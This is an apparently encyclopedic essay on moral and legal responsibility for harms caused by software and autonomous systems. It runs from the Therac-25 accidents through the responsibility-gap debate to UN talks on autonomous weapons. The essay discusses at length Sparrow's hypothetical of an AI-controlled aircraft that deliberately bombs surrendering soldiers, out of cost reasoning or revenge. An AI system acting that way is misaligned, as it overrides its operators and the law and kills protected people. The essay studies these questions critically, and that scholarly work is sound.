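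Another barrier is the belief that **bugs** are inevitable, so nobody is at fault for them. The belief is partly true. Some computer scientists had said that the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence was impossible to write. In 1985 John McCarthy, who had attacked Weizenbaum's book in 1976, complained that they were claiming an authority they did not have. According to the messages in Moore and Horning, the software engineer David Parnas replied that his claim was weaker: nobody could know with confidence that such a program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one.

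Leveson and Turner agreed that complex software can nearly always be made to misbehave, but they did not treat this as an excuse, because a careful company expects errors and designs the machine so that one error cannot kill anyone. The second fatal fault shows why correcting errors one by one was not enough. A counter that could hold numbers only up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the computer skipped the check on the turntable when the counter was at zero. In Yakima in January 1987, an operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

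Leveson and Turner traced most computer-related accidents to errors in the requirements rather than the code, as when the people specifying a system forget a situation it will meet. The program then does exactly what they asked for, so "bug" is the wrong word for what happened. Engineers have also continued to rely on software for safety. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

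**Blaming the computer** is Nissenbaum's version of the excuse argument, but the Therac-25 is a poor example of it. AECL protected itself for months by insisting that its machine could not have caused the burns. Blaming the software would have implicated the company, because the software was its own product. The excuse works better for people who only use a computer, such as a clerk who did not write the program and cannot change it.

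The last barrier is **ownership without liability**. Companies that sell software typically claim full property rights over it, while their licences disclaim responsibility for its faults. AECL did not escape liability altogether, since it made the whole machine and injured patients could sue it, but it did keep an owner's control over the software. In 1987 it refused hospitals' requests to see the source code and to have a printed record of what the machine had done, so they had to rely on AECL's word about a program that only AECL could inspect.

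### Nissenbaum's remedies

Nissenbaum proposed separating accountability from liability, setting a standard of care for people who write software, and imposing strict liability for some kinds of defective software. The lawsuits over the accidents in Georgia and Yakima show why she wanted the separation. AECL settled both out of court, so the plaintiffs could be paid without anyone explaining in public what had happened.

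A standard of care would deal with the excuse about bugs. A court could ask whether AECL had tested the software properly, kept a record of faults, and provided a safeguard that did not depend on the program, without deciding whether a perfect program was possible. Strict liability would go further by giving producers a reason to find faults that no standard mentions. The European Union adopted much of this remedy in a 2024 directive that counts software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

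She argued that institutions, rather than anything inherent in computers, remove accountability. The end of the Therac-25 affair supports this view. In April 1986 AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable its contacts with tape, but did not describe the danger. The FDA ruled that this was not a proper warning and made the company write to hospitals again. It rejected several versions of AECL's repair plan, and after the Yakima accident it asked the company to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. The final plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that cut off the beam independently of the software. AECL became more accountable even though its program was no easier to understand, because it now faced a forum, in Bovens's sense, that could question it and impose consequences.

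However, the FDA could act only on problems it heard about. US law required manufacturers to report serious injuries but did not require hospitals to do so until 1990, and the agency learned of the Georgia accident only after those in Tyler. One of its directors also admitted in an internal memorandum that its staff could not find every way the software might fail. So a good regulator could hold AECL accountable for relying on software alone, but it could not guarantee that the software was safe, and Nissenbaum's diagnosis does not require that guarantee.

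### Systems that look like agents

In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn tried to show designers which ways of arranging work preserve accountability. They argued that only humans can be moral agents, because computers have no intentions of their own. They also argued that designers can weaken people's sense of responsibility in two ways. Designers can give users mechanical tasks whose purpose the users do not see, or they can make the computer look like an agent, for instance by having it speak like a person or letting it make decisions.

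One of Friedman and Kahn's examples was APACHE, a system that predicted whether intensive care patients would survive. Its developers hoped it would help doctors decide when to withdraw treatment. Friedman and Kahn saw nothing wrong with consulting it, but they feared that doctors would come to act on its predictions automatically, and that a doctor who disagreed would seem to be challenging the whole profession's expertise. They wanted designers to avoid human-like interfaces and to involve users in the design.

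Evidence on the first part of their theory came three years later, when Friedman and Lynette Millett reported interviews with 29 computer science students. They found that 83% of the students attributed decisions or intentions to computers, but only 21% consistently held a computer morally responsible for an error. The students were all men with some technical training, so other people may reason differently. Still, most of them could see a machine as making decisions without excusing the people behind it. This suggests that banning human-like design would remove only part of the problem. The Therac-25 had no human-like features, yet a number on a screen misled its operator.

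### A program as trustee

In a 1992 article, the law professor Lawrence Solum imagined a program that helps a trustee, a person who manages property for someone else, such as a child who has inherited money. At first the program only gives advice on investments. As it improves, the trustee routinely approves its proposals. Eventually someone setting up a new trust asks why she should pay for a human at all, and wants to appoint the program.

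A trustee who mismanages the fund must make good the loss, but a program owns nothing to pay with. Solum's answer to this objection was insurance. If the program's mistakes are rare, the premium will be low, and the child gets the money back without anyone having to punish a machine. Human trustees buy insurance too, and nobody thinks this makes them unfit for the role.

This is a strong reply to the sanction argument on compensation. Insurance may also help deter harm, because an insurer has a reason to investigate losses and to charge more for a program that causes them. But the higher premium deters harm only if it influences whoever runs the program or pays its costs. Insurance also works best where money can replace what was lost. The child can recover the fund's 20,000 euros, but no payment could replace the patients who died in Tyler.

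An insured trustee still has a duty to tell the child what the trustee did with the money and why. Solum's program might keep better records than a person would, but the child would still need a court or some other forum where she could challenge its choices. Companies' use of AI agents has since made it more pressing to decide whether the law should also recognise such a program as a person.

### Transferring authority and keeping oversight

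In 1999, Arthur Kuflik asked when handing authority to a computer is rational and when it is an irresponsible abdication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Nissenbaum, because both treat answerability as a crucial part of responsibility. Kuflik thought that a responsible person may defer to a computer for much the same reasons that she defers to a doctor, if she has good evidence that it judges better than she does. He thought she may even give up the power to override individual decisions if overriding them would do more harm than good, but that people must still review the arrangement periodically and keep the power to take the authority back.

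Kuflik's test explains what was wrong at AECL better than a rule that humans must always approve the machine's actions. The operators approved every treatment, but the company's review failed. It dismissed reports of burns and did not tell one hospital about injuries at another. If AECL had treated the first burn as evidence about the machine, it might have withdrawn the machine's authority to turn on the beam by itself before anyone died.

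The test also requires a record to review, and, as Wiener had seen, nuclear war offers none. Officers can study false alarms and exercises, but they cannot review a launch and do better next time. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who met the missile defence programme's advisers in 1985, made the same point about their plans in Moore and Horning. He wrote that if a system was meant to be used "at most once", there might be nobody left to care whether it had worked reliably. By Kuflik's standard, then, periodic review cannot justify delegating a nuclear launch, and any human judgement has to come before the launch.

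## The responsibility gap in learning machines and robot weapons, since 2004

The errors that killed patients in Tyler were already in the Therac-25's software when AECL delivered the machine, so a careful company could have found them. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale develops some of its behaviour after its maker has tested it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it is unfair to hold anybody responsible for some of what such machines do. Philosophers still use his name for the problem and have disputed his argument ever since, mostly in discussions of weapons.

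### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, began with ordinary devices. He held that people are responsible for what they control, and he took control to mean knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A manufacturer transfers control to the user by supplying an operating manual that describes what the device will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

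Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer has control. Matthias imagined an operator on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He then imagined that the vehicle had a program that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gained on Mars.

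The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and would therefore have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

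To support the second premise, he described how programmers lose control by degrees. People can read and correct the rules of an expert system such as MYCIN. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of connection strengths, which nobody can interpret directly, so people can only test it. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error while it works, so errors are unavoidable. His example was a group of lifts in an office building that adapts to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have foreseen this delay.

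The second premise does not fit every learning system. Many neural networks learn only before release and then stay the same until the maker updates them. They can still surprise everyone, but the maker can test the version people will use.

The first premise is more vulnerable, because it does not specify what a person has to control. Someone who switches on a machine that she knows will injure people at random is to blame for the injuries, even though she cannot predict any particular one. She controls whether anyone runs the risk. Matthias saw part of this problem, allowing in a footnote that the lift maker might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he called that a different point. He also dismissed statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But a manufacturer that knows the failure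 rate has decided to accept it, and people can fairly ask whether it should have.

Matthias's conclusion also falls short of a full responsibility gap, which requires that somebody *ought* to be responsible. Nobody thinks that anyone ought to be responsible in the case of the first Mars vehicle. His most troubling example is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Even then, the parents would probably first ask why the manufacturer had not limited the dog's speed.

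### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a case in which it is much harder to accept that nobody is responsible. An aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want revenge for other robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom a court should try instead, and rejected each candidate.

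The **programmer** is to blame if she was careless. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army has accepted the risk. A weapon that learns and makes its own choices may also do things its programmers neither wanted nor could foresee. Sparrow compared programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. The comparison is weak because parents have to let their children go, but engineers do not have to release a weapon capable of revenge.

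The commander could be held responsible because she sent the weapon into battle knowing that it might go wrong. Armies prefer this answer, and they treat artillery shells that land off target the same way. Sparrow accepted it for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thought that a truly autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence that choice without determining it, so he thought it would be unfair to punish her for it.

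This is the weakest step in the argument. Sparrow conceded that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", so a reader cannot tell when a weapon stops resembling artillery. The difference may not matter much, because in both cases the commander used something she could not fully rely on, and the question is whether she had good enough reasons for using it.

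As for the **machine**, Sparrow argued that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity. A robot that could suffer this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would put one person at risk instead of another. So Sparrow used the sanction argument as one step in the gap argument. People who think punishment exists only to prevent further crimes might settle for reprogramming the robot. But few would dispute that blaming any weapon likely to exist soon would be pointless.

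Sparrow ruled out these candidates, but to conclude that using the weapon is wrong, he also needed the premise that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that to kill people without anyone taking responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Prosecutions for war crimes would also become impossible. He made an exception for accidents, and objected only to weapons for which there is typically nobody to hold responsible. That exception may be larger than he intended. It might allow a weapon that attacked lawful targets on a commander's orders in nearly every mission, but committed an inexplicable crime in one mission out of ten thousand.

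Sparrow placed his robots in the same moral position as child soldiers, who decide for themselves whom to shoot but are too young to deserve punishment. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), argued that this position is incoherent, because if a weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, people are. Child soldiers are a good counterexample, since a ten-year-old can make a decision without being fit to stand trial for it.

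But child soldiers are a bad example for Sparrow's purpose. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, pointed out that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Kony wanted atrocities, which makes the case easier than Sparrow's, but Simpson and Müller also held people responsible when they are merely negligent, such as someone who hands a learner driver the keys and stays at home. This leaves Sparrow with the case of a commander who was not negligent, because her weapon had passed every test and had a good record.

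Sparrow did not think that requiring human approval, or what diplomats later called meaningful human control, would solve the problem for long, because combat was becoming too fast for people and an enemy could jam the link to the operator. He also noted that a fighter pilot may fire because a computer has labelled an icon as hostile. If the label is wrong, it remains unclear who is responsible for the mistake, even though the pilot made the final decision.

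### Arkin's checklist

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that engineers could solve Sparrow's problem by making people accept responsibility explicitly before a mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described a partly working prototype called a responsibility advisor. It works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, which the system verifies.
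2. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved.
3. The system displays each rule that obliges the robot to use force, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept the rules one by one.
4. It then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

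Under the design, one operator can immediately stop the robot from firing during the mission, but making it fire against its rules would take two people. The system would report that override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues added that it might be wiser not to allow this override at all.

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype on two scenarios taken from real events. One involved Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, which the laws of war protect, and the other a helicopter crew told to kill a wounded man. In both, the software displayed the right rules to an experimenter playing an untrained user. The researchers tested only the display and left it to later experiments to find out whether operators who tick the boxes make better decisions.

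Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, objected that Arkin had missed the point, because a robot confined to fixed rules is not the kind Sparrow was writing about. It is not the kind Matthias was writing about either, since Arkin's design excludes neural networks from its ethical components and allows no learned changes during a mission. Arkin's proposal therefore doesn't address the philosophical argument, but it is still sensible advice to an army, which can buy weapons that don't learn in the field if such learning is what makes their conduct impossible to answer for.

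A more serious objection is that a typed name proves only that the operator was willing to continue. An operator who has read that the robot will distinguish fighters from civilians still does not know how well it does so in fog. If it fails, the signature makes him easy to blame for a system he barely controlled, what Madeleine Elish later called a moral crumple zone. The checklist is more useful against the excuse argument, because a commander who has typed her name to accept each rule cannot easily claim afterwards that she did not know what the robot would do.

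### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens accepted nearly all of Sparrow's argument, including the assumption that robots could choose their own ends. They proposed that a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, should agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the robots do, an arrangement they called "blank check" responsibility. Accepting this responsibility would be a condition of holding the office, in return for its prestige, and that person would also receive the praise if a robot behaved well. Their precedent was the ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when nothing she did led to it.

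The proposal would probably make leaders more careful. A president who expected to go to prison for a massacre by the robots would want to see their test results. Champagne and Tonkens concluded that if no leader was willing to sign, the army should not deploy the robots. They suggested asking serving officers whether they would accept such terms. But the incentive depends on enforcement, and few courts can punish a sitting president.

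Consent also cannot transfer guilt. If a mother agrees to serve her son's prison sentence, she suffers the penalty but does not become guilty of his crime. Champagne and Tonkens anticipated this kind of objection and answered that blame need not follow a causal link to the act. That is true of paying and resigning, which people often do on behalf of others. It is much less plausible for deserving punishment, and Sparrow's worry was that the commander would not deserve it. If the president does deserve blame, it is probably because she recklessly risked other people's lives, and she would deserve it whether or not she had signed anything.

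### How much error to tolerate

Simpson and Müller rejected the demand that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. They started with the example of a bridge. Engineers design it to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and an official checks their work. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, the deaths are nobody's fault, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would use money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller called the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. The engineer, the user or the regulator is to blame when a system fails within that level, but there may be no one to blame when it fails beyond it.

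For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product is good enough. If regulators accept that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, nobody can judge the drug by one man's hallucinations without counting the other patients. The company may owe him compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. Simpson and Müller would treat robot weapons the same way. A regulator might, for example, permit a robot that killed one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths. They accept that this leaves a gap in blame.

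An obvious objection to robot weapons is that they protect their owners' soldiers while civilians in the enemy country bear the risk. Simpson and Müller considered a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk fivefold for a million people, which is unfair to them. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. Although the benefits are unequal, nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller argued that robot weapons are acceptable only if they resemble the second policy, exposing enemy civilians to less risk than a human army would and keeping that risk as low as the technology allows.

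This is the most convincing of the replies, because it explains why many deaths without a culprit are tolerable and sets a condition that a weapon can fail to meet. Armies would find it hard to prove they had met it, because they would need figures for how often human soldiers kill civilians unlawfully in comparable battles. The regulator would also usually belong to the government that wanted the weapon. The comparison with a bridge also fits some cases better than others. Sparrow's aircraft bombed prisoners because guarding them was expensive, while a flood acts for no reason. If a weapon can weigh such reasons, a low failure rate may not satisfy the victims' relatives.

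Sparrow later gave more weight to the objection that killing people by machine fails to show them respect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replied that autonomous weapons do not differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Simpson and Müller had made a similar point about artillery, which kills at a distance but is no longer considered an insult. Sparrow's objection, if sound, would apply even if a general took full responsibility for every death, so it is not an argument from accountability.

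### Command and supervision

Other philosophers argued that commanders can have control. In 2019 Johannes Himmelreich argued that a commander controls an outcome if it reliably happens when she gives the order and reliably does not when she refrains, however the weapon produces it. His account covers commanders who had a real choice between deploying the weapon, which was risky, and holding it back, which was not. A murderer who leaves the choice of victim to chance has control in this sense, even if he hoped for a different victim.

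Himmelreich set aside what the commander knows, and his reply is incomplete without it. If a woman hires a plumber with excellent references and he steals from her neighbour, the theft depended on her decision to hire him, but she is not to blame for it. A commander whose weapon had shown no sign of trouble is in a similar position. In the cases that matter most to the gap argument, she may therefore have control and still not deserve blame, because she could not reasonably have known what the weapon would do.

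Sven Nyholm had argued two years earlier that participants in the debate exaggerated robots' independence. A military robot pursues goals that officers have set, officers can stop using it, and engineers update it when they dislike the results. He therefore described people and robots as collaborators, with the people in charge. If an adult and a child rob a bank, and the child carries the gun and does most of the work, the adult who planned the robbery and gives the orders is still the one to blame. On this view, the main difficulty is deciding which human is most responsible.

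Sebastian Köhler objected in 2020 that present machines lack the abilities that collaboration requires, and that it is simpler to regard them as instruments. This barely affects Nyholm's conclusion, since people are also responsible for how they use instruments. The greater difficulty is that supervision does not make a robot's first unexpected killing the engineers' fault. It lets them correct the robot afterward, and makes them clearly responsible if they ignore the first killing and there is a second. Kuflik's periodic review has the same limit.

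### Whether a gap would matter

Part of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. Only one concerns who is culpable. The others arise when people cannot explain what a system did, when officials cannot answer to the public for it, or when engineers and users do not recognise their duties. Better records and clearer duties could close these three gaps without making anyone culpable.

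Daniel Tigard argued in the same year that technology creates no responsibility gap at all. In his view, when something goes wrong, people can almost always trace the act to someone's character, ask for reasons, or impose consequences. He thought people could even do some of this with machines, for instance by correcting their behaviour. His argument counters the claim that nobody can answer for the act in any sense, but Sparrow could accept all of it and still ask who deserves to be punished for killing the prisoners.

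Peter Königs asked in 2022 why it should matter if nobody is responsible. If everyone involved took proper care, it is hard to say what is missing when nobody is blamed, and governments can deter carelessness and compensate victims by other means. But many people feel that when an autonomous aircraft kills prisoners, it is a crime, and that a crime needs a culprit. They may feel this way because they imagine a pilot in the cockpit. Much of the dispute depends on whether the aircraft is only a device or really acted for reasons. If it is only a device, the killing was a terrible accident, and accidents do not need culprits. If it acted for reasons, there was a wrongful act but no wrongdoer who can answer for it, and Königs's question is harder to dismiss.

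John Danaher, a legal scholar in Ireland, has written on both sides of this question. In a 2016 paper he cited psychological research suggesting that people who see harm look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. He argued that robots will cause more harm for which no one deserves to suffer, and he called the result a retribution gap. He warned that the public might blame a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law, but added that opponents of retribution might welcome the chance to argue for something better.

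This claim is about how people react, so it can be true even if the wish to punish is irrational. It does not support Sparrow's conclusion by itself. If nobody deserves punishment, a court that punishes nobody has treated everyone justly, even if the public is dissatisfied. But governments have a reason to decide in advance who will investigate and who will pay, because people might otherwise be made scapegoats.

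In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps may be good. Some decisions are tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important, as when a hospital has two dying patients and one ventilator. The doctor who chooses may feel guilty for years although she did nothing wrong. Leaving such choices to a machine could spare her that guilt.

Danaher's argument is humane, and it applies to choices for which blame was never appropriate. But somebody has to decide which patients the machine will favour, and that person makes the tragic choice for everyone at once. The doctor's distress may also be useful, because a hospital whose staff dread choosing between patients has a strong motive to buy another ventilator. A machine that makes the choice for them would weaken that motive. Danaher's case is therefore stronger for choices that nobody could have avoided than for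 those that result from a lack of money or planning.

### Liability without blame

Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together and concluded that makers could not fairly be liable for what they could not control. Legal liability has never depended on control, as strict liability shows. The European product liability directive of 2024 requires courts deciding whether a product was defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Legislators can assign liability for a learning machine to whomever they choose, regardless of blame. Simpson and Müller saw that a legislature might have good reason to impose liability for every failure of a robot weapon, including those that were nobody's fault, because it would encourage manufacturers to prevent more failures.

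Criminal liability is more difficult, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that could apply. One is command responsibility, under which a superior answers for subordinates' crimes that she should have prevented. It presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine without intentions cannot do, so courts or legislators would have to adapt it. Courts could also punish the commander for her own conduct, but only if she was reckless.

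The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argued that unpredictability does not remove human responsibility. In his view, politicians and commanders who know, or should know, that a learning weapon may behave unexpectedly are morally responsible if they use it and the result is unjust. Designers, manufacturers and operators share that responsibility. Each is responsible jointly with the others for the whole outcome, as the members of a drone crew are when one identifies a man burying a bomb, another gives the order and a third fires. Miller also argued that governments can close responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs, because people who take on a role acquire new moral duties.

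Miller's approach works well when an army assigns someone to test a weapon before every campaign and that person fails to do it. It helps less when everyone did their job. Miller himself distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, and the debate has stopped roughly at that distinction. Philosophers have found several good ways to make someone explain a death, pay compensation for it and prevent the next one. They have not agreed on whether anyone deserves blame when careful people use a well-tested machine and it does something terrible, or on whether it is a problem if nobody does.

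### Machines that can give reasons

Matthias described a responsible person as someone who can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or whom others can rightly resent or praise. Nyholm similarly described responsible agents as able to understand criticism and either defend or change their conduct, and said that a self-driving car could do neither. These criteria easily distinguished people from machines in 2004, and still did in 2017.

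Language-model agents have made it much harder to judge whether a machine can answer for its decisions. A user can ask such an agent why it cancelled an order, and it may point to the instruction it followed, admit that it misread it, and handle the next order differently. Judged only by the conversation, the agent passes Nyholm's test. But the explanation comes from the same neural network that made the mistake, so Matthias's observation that people can only test a network and watch its behaviour applies to the explanation too. The agent may also have nothing to lose. Sparrow's argument that a machine cannot be punished requires only that it cannot suffer, and fluent conversation is poor evidence of whether it can.

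Miller argued that machines cannot be responsible because they cannot recognise or care about moral considerations. At best, he argued, they follow non-moral substitutes, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in light-blue uniforms who are not close to anyone else. This describes a targeting program better than it describes a language model, which can discuss whether an order is cruel without reducing cruelty to features such as the colour of a uniform. Miller could reply that discussing cruelty well is different from caring about it. If so, no conversation with the machine could refute him on its own, and the disagreement is about what caring consists of.

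A machine's reasons may be more useful for judging the people around it than the machine itself. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, and that an AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Investigators can use such a record as evidence against the commander. A record made at the time is also more trustworthy than an explanation a machine or an officer composes afterwards, provided the record captures what influenced the decision.

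This affects the responsibility gap argument even if machines are never responsible for anything. In that argument, the careful commander escapes blame because she could not have known what her weapon would do. She could not claim this if the weapon's records had shown for weeks that it was treating the burden of guarding prisoners as a reason to kill them, and she had the time and the duty to read those records.

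## Autonomous weapons before the United Nations, 2012–2026

In 2009 Sparrow and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted governments to restrict military robots by treaty. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation based in New York, published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic on 19 November 2012. The report called for a ban on weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Much of it concerned whether such weapons could tell civilians from soldiers, but it also adopted Sparrow's argument that a court could not justly hold anyone responsible for what the weapons did.

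Sparrow had asked who would deserve punishment. No treaty can make a person deserve it, so Human Rights Watch concentrated on whether a court could convict anyone, or make anyone pay damages, under existing law, a question that governments could do something about.

### Why a court might convict nobody

Human Rights Watch set out its full legal case in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks near a village, and it attacks a bus full of refugees.

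The weapon has committed no crime, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind and it has none. The commander would be guilty if she had sent it to kill the refugees, and Human Rights Watch accepted that such cases are easy to decide. If she knowingly took an unreasonable risk, her guilt may depend on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. If she had good reason to trust the weapon, she has probably committed no crime.

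Prosecutors might turn instead to command responsibility, but that doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. The superior must also have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argued that a commander may learn of the weapon's attack only after it is over, and that she cannot punish the weapon.

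The refugees' families could try suing the manufacturer, but American law makes this very difficult. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because the law protects the government from claims arising from combat in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the companies. Contractors also have a defence if they followed government-approved specifications and warned the government of the dangers they knew about. A family that got past these rules would still have to prove, probably from another continent, that secret software was defective.

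Human Rights Watch was right that all three routes could fail, but they can also fail when people make every decision. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 of its personnel and prosecuted none, because its investigators concluded that nobody had attacked the hospital intentionally. So the lack of a criminal conviction does not by itself distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons.

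The investigation does suggest a possible difference. The investigators learned by questioning those involved that the aircraft's coordinates had pointed to an empty field, and that the crew had then chosen the nearby building because it seemed to match a description. Nobody can question the weapon that attacked the bus, so if it kept no usable record, an inquiry might establish only that it had fired.

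### The reply that commanders and states remain responsible

Military lawyers replied that the critics had overlooked the human decisions made before an attack. Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling the particular engagement, because somebody programs the weapon and somebody decides to use it in a given place at a given time. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell buses from tanks down a road crowded with refugees has made an unlawful decision before the weapon fires.

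The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman added in the same year that critics focused too much on trials of individuals. The law of war has mostly relied on holding states responsible for what their armed forces do. A state can owe compensation even if no prosecutor proves that anyone had criminal intent.

This reply is correct about the law, but state responsibility often produces payment without accountability. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on who had done wrong. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The families also depended on their own government to bring the case. People whose government is weak, or is the one that attacked them, would get little help this way.

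The Pentagon issued its own rules, Directive 3000.09, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The directive, which the department revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer may activate a weapon that then selects and attacks targets with no human in the loop, provided the weapon has passed its tests and, in most cases, senior officials have approved it both before development and before the forces receive it. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

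The directive makes it easier to identify who accepted the risk of using a weapon. If the weapon had often attacked buses in tests, the officials who approved it would have to explain themselves, at least inside the department. The directive helps less in the case Sparrow cared about, in which the tests went well and everyone took care. Schmitt and Human Rights Watch would probably agree that the commander in that case is not a criminal. They disagree about whether armies may use a weapon that can cause harm for which the commander is not criminally responsible. The answer depends partly on how often such harm would occur, since the law already tolerates occasional malfunctions.

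### A principle that both sides could sign

Governments held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

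Supporters and opponents of a ban could both accept this principle because it forbids no weapon. Supporters could read it as requiring states to give up any weapon for which no human can answer, and opponents could read it as confirming Schmitt's view that humans already answer for every weapon. Like the IBM page without its second sentence, the principle states that a machine cannot be accountable but draws no conclusion about what a machine may decide.

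The principle also does not address the gap argument. Matthias and Sparrow feared that the commander would lose responsibility and nobody would gain it, not that it would pass to the weapon. A government can sincerely affirm that accountability never passes to machines and still be unable to name anyone accountable for the bus.

The sentence has some use against the excuse argument, because a government that has endorsed it cannot easily blame the weapon at an inquiry. However, the principles are not binding, and no outside body has the job of questioning a government that ignores them.

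### Meaningful human control

Many critics wanted a rule about how people use weapons as well as a statement about who is responsible. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed that every attack be under "meaningful human control". The phrase caught on partly because nobody had defined it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in 2018 with two conditions they called tracking and tracing.

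A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

An officer might launch a drone to search a valley for two hours and destroy air defence radars without killing civilians. If a family has pitched a tent beside a radar and the drone attacks anyway, it fails the tracking condition, even though it hit the kind of object it was built to hit. If it detects the tent and breaks off the attack, it has responded to the officer's reasons without further instruction from her. If the drone sometimes mistakes weather stations for radars, and the officer's only training was a one-day course that did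 not mention this, she does not understand the drone well enough to meet the tracing condition. Unless somebody else involved does, the drone is not under meaningful human control, even if she has a button to call it back.

This account explains why human approval can be neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The United States made a similar point in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, arguing that an operator who reflexively approves every strike the system recommends may control the weapon completely while exercising hardly any judgement. This is one reason American officials prefer to speak of judgement rather than control.

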